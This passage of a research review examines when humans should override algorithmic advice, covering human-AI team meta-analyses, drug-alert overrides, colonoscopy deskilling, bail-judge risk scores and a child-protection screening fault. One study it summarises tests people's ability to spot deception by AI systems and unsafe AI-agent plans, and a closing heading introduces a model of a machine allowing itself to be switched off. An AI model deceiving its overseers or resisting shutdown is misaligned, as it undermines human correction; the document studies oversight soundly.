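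### Better than the person, worse than the machine

The Ohio State results come from one task and one kind of prediction. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, covering medicine and many other fields. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the experiments yielded 370 comparisons.

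The researchers compared different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The average pair did not achieve synergy by the standards that Gaube and colleagues set out.

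Vaccaro and colleagues found two factors that made a large difference:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of person or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each worked alone | −0.54 |

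The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI. The person can supply the idea and leave the routine detail to the AI, whereas in most decision tasks both produce a complete answer and the person chooses between them.

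In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and so could override it. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

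These figures let us calculate the minimum number of times that overrides helped or hurt. The bird AI made 27 errors in 100, and people working with it made 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, or 63%. On the hotel reviews, the AI made 27 errors and people working with it made 31. They must have replaced at least four of its 73 correct answers with wrong ones, plus one more for every error they corrected.

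Giving a person the final say lowered accuracy most where the AI outperformed people, which is where organisations are most likely to adopt AI. But most of these experiments counted all errors equally, so they don't show whether overrides prevented enough of the most harmful errors to justify the loss of accuracy.

The average is also a weak guide to any particular system, because results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain. Researchers may have chosen tasks that differ from those in real workplaces. Publication bias is less of a worry, because it would probably favour successes, which would make the true average even lower.

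### What newer studies confirm and revise

Most of those experiments used older AI that classified images or predicted outcomes. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review by the same researchers, combines 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Almost none of these papers were in their earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

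More capable AI has therefore not removed the problem, but the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that early errors could affect every later stage.

The 2026 review partly revises the 2024 one. In the earlier review, neither explanations nor dividing the work between person and AI made a significant difference, although only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. In the later review, pairs that divided the work did better by both standards, and explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed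 in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. They re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review and found that a typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials, without practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

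In experiments that gave explanations without feedback, person and AI together performed clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it came from 24 comparisons and its margin of error included zero. None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so the difference could have another cause. Berger and colleagues say experiments need to test the effect of feedback directly.

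Their explanation is plausible, since people can hardly learn which predictions to reject without being told which were wrong. But hospitals can't always provide the feedback that a laboratory can. Berger and colleagues note that learning suffers when feedback is delayed or unreliable. A nurse who wrongly ignores a patient may not find out until after her shift has ended. If she steps in early and the patient stays well, she may never know whether the patient needed the intervention.

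*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), an experiment outside medicine, directly measured how AI help affects people's ability to correct AI. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by AI systems and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Groups of three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted.

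One kind of help offered three possible answers from an AI model, each with a short reason, in random order. On questions the model got wrong when tested alone, people's accuracy fell from 37% without help to 21% with it. The other kind broke the task into smaller questions and filled in the AI's high-confidence answers. Accuracy on the AI's errors fell similarly, from 36% to 22%. In the earlier formula, h dropped by about two fifths in both cases.

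Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the three options and 64.5% with the smaller questions, because people also spoiled fewer of the AI's correct answers. These totals alone would not show the loss of useful corrections. With detailed unsafe plans, where a missed error matters most, accuracy fell from 90% to 81% and 85%, respectively.

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change. Their raters also weren't clinicians. But the pattern matches the Ohio State results, and it appeared even though the researchers hid which of the three answers the model ranked first. When the model's first choice was wrong and another option was right, raters who picked one of the options chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test on detecting lies by AI and 16% of the time in a test on values.

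People and the AI made different mistakes when they worked separately. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78%, compared with 65% for the AI alone. The researchers tried many automatic rules for deciding whose answer to use, mostly based on how confident each was. On average, even the best rules did slightly worse than using the better of the two.

### Counting the same evidence twice

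People who neither blindly trust AI advice nor dismiss it can still misuse it. For example, they may treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modeled this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

In one example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is just 6.5%, because healthy patients are so much more common. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, the chance rises to 83%.

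Now suppose the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and raises a flag whenever she does. Its agreement adds no information, so the chance of disease stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion would believe the chance is 83%, and might start a harmful treatment for a disease the patient probably doesn't have.

In the general model, a clinician estimates an unknown quantity, such as the severity of an illness, by combining a background expectation with her own evidence and the AI's. The precision, or exactness, of each is written as p for the background expectation, c for the clinician's evidence and a for the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the clinician already has.

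If she weighs each source by its precision but ignores the overlap, her average squared error is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + c + a

The first term is the error she would make if the sources really were independent. The second is the error added by overlap, because the AI gives her less new information and she counts the shared evidence twice. Her error alone is 1/(p + c), and the AI's alone is 1/(p + a).

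The table applies the model with p and c both set to 1. The last column shows what she could achieve if she correctly accounted for the overlap.

| AI's precision | Overlap | Clinician alone | AI alone | Both, ignoring overlap | Both, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.528 | 0.493 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.432 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.198 |

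In the top row, a weak AI that mostly repeats what the clinician already knows makes her perform worse than she would alone, even though its information is accurate. An equally weak AI with mostly new information helps her. In the bottom row, the AI has so much better information than the clinician that her small mistake in combining the evidence outweighs what she adds, so the AI does slightly better without her.

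Amin and colleagues show that if less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the clinician's, even weak advice from the AI always helps her. Above half, the AI must reach a certain precision to do more good than harm. They also argue that better AI will not necessarily reduce the overlap, because a system that draws more information from the same records will collect new and familiar facts in roughly the same proportion. Developers could reduce the overlap by training AI to predict what clinicians miss.

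The model also implies that AI alone will eventually outperform any person who keeps making this mistake. This follows from its assumptions that the clinician never learns, that she knows exactly how precise the AI is on average, and that the AI's errors are ordinary random noise. The model leaves out rare types of patient for whom the AI is badly wrong. People most want an override for those patients, so the model is a weak basis for removing it.

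Correlation neglect probably doesn't fully explain the worst Ohio State results. A clinician who counts shared evidence twice still gives her own reading its usual weight, but is too confident when it matches the AI's prediction. The participants who rated emergencies as routine could have judged them correctly without the AI, which suggests they gave its number too much weight, in addition to any double counting.

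### Why clinicians reject drug alerts

Clinicians tend to make the opposite mistake with drug-safety alerts. Prescribing software warns them when a new drug might interact with another, duplicate it or trigger a recorded allergy. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than machine learning. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

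Many alerts are needless, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined more than 150,000 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. In Nanji and colleagues' 2018 study of hospital inpatients, clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate.

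In the outpatient figures, clinicians rightly rejected about 28 of every 100 alerts, wrongly rejected about 25, and accepted the other 47. If all 47 accepted alerts were correct, clinicians rejected 25 of 72 correct alerts, or about a third. If some of the 47 were needless, the share was higher. Either way, it is far above the 5% rate of wrongful overrides in the earlier illustration.

The overall figure again combines very different results for different types of alert. In the outpatient study, reviewers approved of 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of overrides of alerts about drugs and kidney function. Hospitals could therefore remove many allergy alerts at little risk, which would make the kidney alerts easier to notice. Asking clinicians to override all alerts less often would make them accept needless warnings along with important ones.

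Timing is one likely reason that clinicians dismiss these alerts while the Ohio State participants readily followed bad predictions. A prediction arrives while the clinician is still forming a judgement, whereas a drug alert interrupts a decision she has already made. The two groups also differ in experience. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of needless alerts has learned to expect another, as pilots do with needless collision warnings, while the Ohio State participants saw only ten cases.

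### Do doctors keep the skill to override?

Overriding an AI also takes skills that clinicians may lose if they use AI for long enough, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

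Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives results for 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI assistance. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they performed afterwards. This is a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

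Random assignment makes it unlikely that doctors kept the AI for difficult cases, but patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The patients may therefore have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline. They had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, but the drop was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. This could mean that skilled doctors had more skill to lose, or that some centres had unusually high detection rates in the three months before the AI arrived and then returned to normal.

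Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may instead have come to expect the AI's prompts and paid less attention without them, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers' cautious conclusion that the results suggest "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", which is consistent with either explanation.

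A Norwegian trial was more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth (polyp) of at least five millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
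|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After both groups stopped using it, neither did significantly better or worse than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a drop that large is unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors. But the Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so a smaller decline would fit both studies.

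The experienced Norwegian doctors also had little reason to come to depend on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. Pedersen and colleagues saw a benefit only among the seven less experienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial therefore has less evidence about the less experienced doctors, who were the most likely to have relied on the software.

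Both studies measured how well doctors work without the AI. They need that skill if the software breaks down, and it probably also helps them notice what the software misses. But the Ohio State participants could judge patients well alone and still followed a misleading prediction, so keeping the skill doesn't guarantee that a doctor will use it.

Doctors who learn with AI from the beginning may never develop the skill to work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI later scored better on quality measures than those taught conventionally. But the study compared only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in the trainees' ability.

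## Bail judges and child-protection screeners: overriding a risk score

The Ohio State researchers knew what later happened to every patient in their experiment, but courts have no such complete record. When a US judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble if released. This makes it hard to tell whether the judge was right to reject a computer's recommendation to release them.

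In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. They concluded that most judges made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, while about one in ten made them better.

### What the judges saw

By law, bail judges in this city may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest before the case ends. The researchers call either outcome misconduct. The city's pretrial service gives judges a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A simple formula adds up points for facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges. If the score for a new arrest reaches 6, as it did in about 16% of cases, the report recommends detention. Otherwise it recommends release, usually with regular check-ins.

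The report also contains facts the formula leaves out, such as the defendant's race, address and telephone number and a detailed description of the charge. Judges usually decide from the report before the hearing, which is by video and generally lasts less than five minutes.

The bail judges may override the algorithm's recommendation for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

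### Filling in the missing outcomes

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Ranking judges by the misconduct of the people they release would have favored strict judges, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct. With the release rate held equal, a judge's results can differ from the algorithm's only if she ranks defendants differently, even if she is stricter than its designers.

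Suppose the judge and the algorithm would each release 80 people, and they agree on 70 of them. Court records show how the ten people released only by the judge behaved. The ten whom only the algorithm would have released stayed in jail, so researchers have to estimate how they would have behaved.

The researchers relied on judges' rotating shifts. Among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely decides who gets which judge, so every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release almost everyone whose score is below a certain level, and their records show how that whole group behaves when free. Where no judge had released everyone, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a series of score cut-offs.

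The conclusions depend heavily on this step. If the researchers had instead assumed that none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, or that all of them would have, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. In a more cautious version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

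### Most overrides made decisions worse

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher with the judges' overrides than under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have had less misconduct if they had picked the people to release at random. The version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 kept the conclusions about how judges compared with the algorithm and with random release.

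The comparison with random choice is the most surprising result and also the least certain. The working paper estimates that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Among the people judges did release, 15.9% committed misconduct. Judges released 83% of defendants, so if the estimate is right, only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct, which means judges tended to detain the safer defendants.

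But if the 14.7% estimate were one point too low, which is well within its margin of error, the detained defendants would have been almost as risky as the released ones. The "nearly 70%" figure is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of error stretching from roughly 42% to 97%. A safer conclusion is that the typical judge's choice of whom to detain contained little useful information. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer, and it fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone.

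The algorithm in this city was also crude. Angelova and colleagues tested a machine-learning model that used the same facts and would have cut misconduct by a further 0.4 points. About 95% of judges did worse than that model. As the earlier formula predicts, fewer people can improve on a better algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did well, the researchers divided them into two groups. The better group contained every judge with more than a 10% chance of matching or beating the algorithm, so it probably included some who did slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the other group's was 3.5 points above it.

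Experience, political party, gender, race and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper.

Both groups also used the facts behind the score in much the same way. The researchers modeled each group's habits, using only facts that the algorithm also had, and calculated that the two groups would have had nearly identical results if the judges had followed those habits consistently. In reality, the better judges did better than they would have by following their habits, and the others did worse. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from information that the algorithm did not use.

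A survey of 28 of the judges suggests that information was about defendants' mental health, drug or alcohol problems and finances. The better judges gave these factors more weight when deciding whether to set money bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race.

The groups also attached different conditions to release. The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the better ones did for defendants with similar scores. Setting money bail requires a judge to guess what a defendant can afford, and the report has no information about that. The better judges more often ordered supervision, no contact with the victim, or conditions to deal with drug and alcohol problems.

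The better judges may therefore have succeeded partly by preventing misconduct through supervision or treatment, rather than only by predicting it more accurately. That would still be a benefit of human discretion, but a court could keep it by letting judges choose the conditions of release while the algorithm decided whom to release.

The weaker judges were misled by facts that seemed relevant but did little to predict misconduct. They were less willing than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address. They were also more willing to release people whom pretrial staff had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, or who were charged with violence against an adult, although both predicted misconduct.

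Some judges also overreacted to recent events. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges responded after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person. Yet over the next four shifts, judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, while the better judges' release rates hardly changed. The rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. By the fourth shift, release rates were back to normal. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, so there is no sign that the additional people detained were riskier.

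### When the advice changes but the score does not

Courts usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell whether judges are responding to the score or the recommendation. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to measure the effect of the recommendation alone.

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges already received a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant, based on a points system described in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). A defendant with another case pending got seven points. Earlier misdemeanour convictions, a previous failure to appear and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two points each. Someone with all four had 13 points, the highest moderate score. An otherwise identical person who could not show sufficient means of support had 14 and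 was rated high risk. In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the points system stayed the same.

Before the change, about 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail. Afterwards, lenient decisions in this group rose by half.

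The recommendation may not have caused the whole increase, because the new law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the level by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk. The level changed there but the recommendation did not, so any jump in judges' decisions meant that they were using the level. They had been doing so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off for high risk.

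A second check supports the same conclusion. Some people faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so a "low risk" label gave the judge no new information. The rate of lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. A judge's error is visible when someone she releases commits a crime, but not when she detains someone who would have caused no trouble. Once the legislature had recommended release, it shared the blame when a release went wrong. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure.

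The evidence fits that explanation, but judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Either way, the people who design a recommendation can change how often others override it without making anyone better at spotting errors. A rise in lenient decisions also doesn't show that decisions became more accurate.

Fear of blame can push judges towards harsh recommendations too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny had reduced overrides without noticeably improving those that remained.

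### A trial with and without the score

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city always had the algorithm's report, so their results can't show how they would have done without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this by randomising whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge then either required cash bail or released the person on a signed promise to return. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests.

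A mistake could be releasing someone who was then arrested again, or requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested if released. Court records show only the first kind of mistake, but randomising which cases come with a score lets researchers work out the change in the second. Suppose that in each half of the trial, 75 of every 100 people would not be arrested again if released. If the judge releases 55 of those 75 without the score and 60 with it, needless cash bail falls from 20 people to 15. The researchers can see the increase from 55 to 60 directly. Because the two halves contain the same mix of people, they can conclude that needless bail fell by five without knowing that the total is 75.

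Seeing the recommendation made the judge about six percentage points more likely to decide in line with it, but did not measurably change the overall error rate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. They could calculate only a range, because nobody knows how people would have behaved on release when the judge required bail but the algorithm would not have. The range still showed that the algorithm would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The judge was the better choice if needless bail was at least 1.8 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. The researchers varied this ratio from 0.01 to 100, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any value.

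This result and the one from the mid-Atlantic city can both be true because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, including how strict they were. A score can rank people well and still lead to poor decisions if its designers recommend bail at too low a level of risk. The designers could fix this by raising the cut-off, and a judge who overrides the harsh recommendations is correcting their mistake.

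The two courts also used different algorithms, and the Dane County judge may have been as skilled as the best 10% elsewhere. The results cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. They are still a good reason not to assume that judges everywhere do worse than their algorithms.

### Screeners with a faulty score

The software in each of these courts worked as its designers intended. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made a child-protection tool display wrong scores, and staff had to make decisions without knowing about it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how they coped.

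Screeners at the county's hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. For each child in a report, it estimated the risk that the county would later place the child outside the home and the risk that somebody would report the child again. It displayed the highest of these scores. If the placement score was 18 or above, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval.

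The fault was that some queries of a family's records wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a family with a history as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, which let them compare the screeners' decisions with both the displayed score and the correct one.

| Reports | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
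| Labelled "mandatory" on screen | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" on screen, but not according to the correct score | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they never saw, more closely than the displayed ones. They were particularly good at overriding scores that were too low. Among cases that should have had the "mandatory" label, they investigated about the same share whatever the screen displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

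Screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They still investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labelled "mandatory", compared with about 45% of all the reports they had a choice about. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. Albright's explanation for judges may also apply to screeners. Failing to visit an abused child is a visible mistake, while a needless investigation distresses the family but attracts little attention. The approval rule may also have contributed.

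Later outcomes suggest that the screeners were right to reject the low scores. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. As with bail, though, outcomes are available only for the cases that screeners chose to pursue.

The screeners could do this because they had heard or read the caller's account and had time to check the county's own records, where the family's history was still correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the records themselves, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who have only ever supervised a machine.

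The tool did not list the facts behind its scores. If it had, a screener might have spotted the zeros and reported the fault. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that screeners might have trusted such a list and stopped opening the records. Seeing the data did not protect the Ohio State nurses from bad predictions.

The results from De-Arteaga and colleagues show that people can make up for corrupted data if they can reach the true facts by another route, which is close to the safety valve that Dekker and Woods describe. They do not show that screeners predict harm to children better than a working score does. The study counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from what the same software should have produced, so it did not measure the software's own mistakes. The weaker bail judges, by contrast, overrode an algorithm that had the right facts about the defendant and replaced its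 prediction with a less accurate one of their own.

### Asking a supervisor first

Allegheny County's approval rule limits overrides in only one direction. A screener can investigate a low-scoring report freely but needs approval to close one with a very high placement score. This makes sense if failing to investigate a child in danger is far worse than investigating needlessly. The rule was more than a formality, but it didn't prevent overrides. Screeners and supervisors together closed about a third of the cases labelled "mandatory".

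Among cases with a correct placement score of 18 or above, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the approval rule from the effect of seeing the score and the label. They also do not report how often supervisors refused a request, which would show how much the supervisors checked.

An approval rule is useful only if supervisors block a larger share of wrong overrides than of right ones. Suppose screeners ask to close 100 high-scoring cases, and 60 of the requests are right. If the supervisor approves 90% of the right requests and half of the wrong ones, the rule prevents 20 wrong overrides and six right ones. If the supervisor sees only the same score and summary as the screener, her approval rates for right and wrong requests may be almost equal. The rule then just makes overrides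 slower and rarer. A supervisor who listens to the call or opens the family's file is more likely to tell right requests from wrong ones.

Requiring a supervisor's approval can also tilt advice toward detention. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers may recommend that the judge depart from the algorithm if their supervisor agrees. They did so in about 8% of cases, and nearly all of these recommendations were for detention. Supervisors have the same reason as judges to fear a release that goes wrong, so requiring their approval may do little to protect defendants from needless detention.

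### Is prediction a judge's only proper aim?

Angelova and colleagues grade judges on one result, the misconduct of the people they release. A judge with other aims could score badly while doing exactly what she meant to do. The law in this city leaves little room for that defence, because it forbids judges to weigh anything except the risk of misconduct. (Sentencing is different. There, judges may pursue several aims at once, and the researchers acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply.)

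The researchers also tested whether the weaker judges were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing serious crimes more than missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller gaps between their release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

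These checks make it hard to attribute the result to a difference in values, but the measure is still incomplete. New arrests are an imperfect measure of new crime because they depend partly on where the police are looking. Detention also harms some people far more than others. McKay notes that even a few days in jail can make a defendant lose their job and make a conviction more likely, because people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. If two defendants are equally risky, a judge might want to release the one whom detention would harm more, but the algorithm and the law in this city treat them alike. Anyone who thinks the law is wrong about that will be less troubled by some of the judges' departures from the score.

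Child-protection screeners have more freedom. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners should consider risk alongside what the caller said, any recent investigation and the staff available. A screener may accept a high score but still close the report because a colleague visited the family last week. Counting every such decision as a rejection of the tool would exaggerate how much the screeners distrusted it.

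Courts also need people to accept their decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that a score that misrepresents someone's risk can damage the legitimacy of the judge who relies on it, and examines how judges' concern about this affects their use of scores. A defendant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision to jail them, and some laws give people a right to human review of automated decisions. These considerations support having a judge who listens and explains more strongly than they support a five-minute video hearing whose outcome the judge has usually decided beforehand.

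### Could courts reserve overrides for the best judges?

If 10% of judges improve on the algorithm and 90% do worse, a court could let only the better ones override it, but the gain would be small. The averages for the two groups imply that the better group handled about 22% of cases. If every judge followed the algorithm while keeping the same release rate, misconduct would fall by 2.4 points. Letting the better group keep overriding would reduce it by only about another 0.3 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers used the same cases to identify the better judges and to measure their performance.

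The performance of individual judges is also difficult to compare. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone can move the measured rate for 500 people by about three percentage points in either direction, more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. For a judge with 100 cases, chance can move it by about eight points. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well any individual judge performs.

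A judge's past results partly predict later ones. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose earlier record predicted one extra point of misconduct relative to the algorithm had, on average, 0.69 extra points in the later half. This is enough to show that skill exists and lasts, and perhaps to decide who should train new judges. But it is a poor basis for taking a power away from a particular judge, who could fairly argue that her record was bad luck.

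Defendants could also complain that, because cases are assigned to judges by chance, chance would decide whether anyone could depart from the score for them. A judge without override authority would produce no further evidence of her own judgement, so she could never show that she had improved.

Courts could instead try to spread what the better judges know. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges to disregard race, to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail, and to regularly review what happened to the people they released. They also suggest adding the better judges' information to the algorithm. But those judges used what they knew about a defendant's mental health or addiction partly to choose suitable conditions for release. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention might use the same information to keep more people who are ill in jail.

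A court could also restrict the reasons for an override. It could let every judge reject a recommendation based on a factual error, such as someone else's conviction in the defendant's record. It could ask for more justification from a judge who only disagrees about the risk. This would preserve the protection that the Allegheny screeners provided, which a court would lose if it took override authority away from nine in ten judges.

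Studies of businesses also suggest that human overrides often make results worse, but they support different limits on overrides. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who overrode more recommendations ended up with worse hires. An employer might therefore benefit from capping overrides. A cap would be less promising for the bail judges, since the good and bad judges overrode equally often.

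Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts company and found that merchants reduced profits overall when they could override its software. But their overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing. The company could have restricted overrides to those products without deciding which merchants had the best judgement. A newer product also has less sales history for software to learn from, so a merchant is more likely to know something that isn't in the software's data.

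## A formal model of a machine that lets itself be switched off

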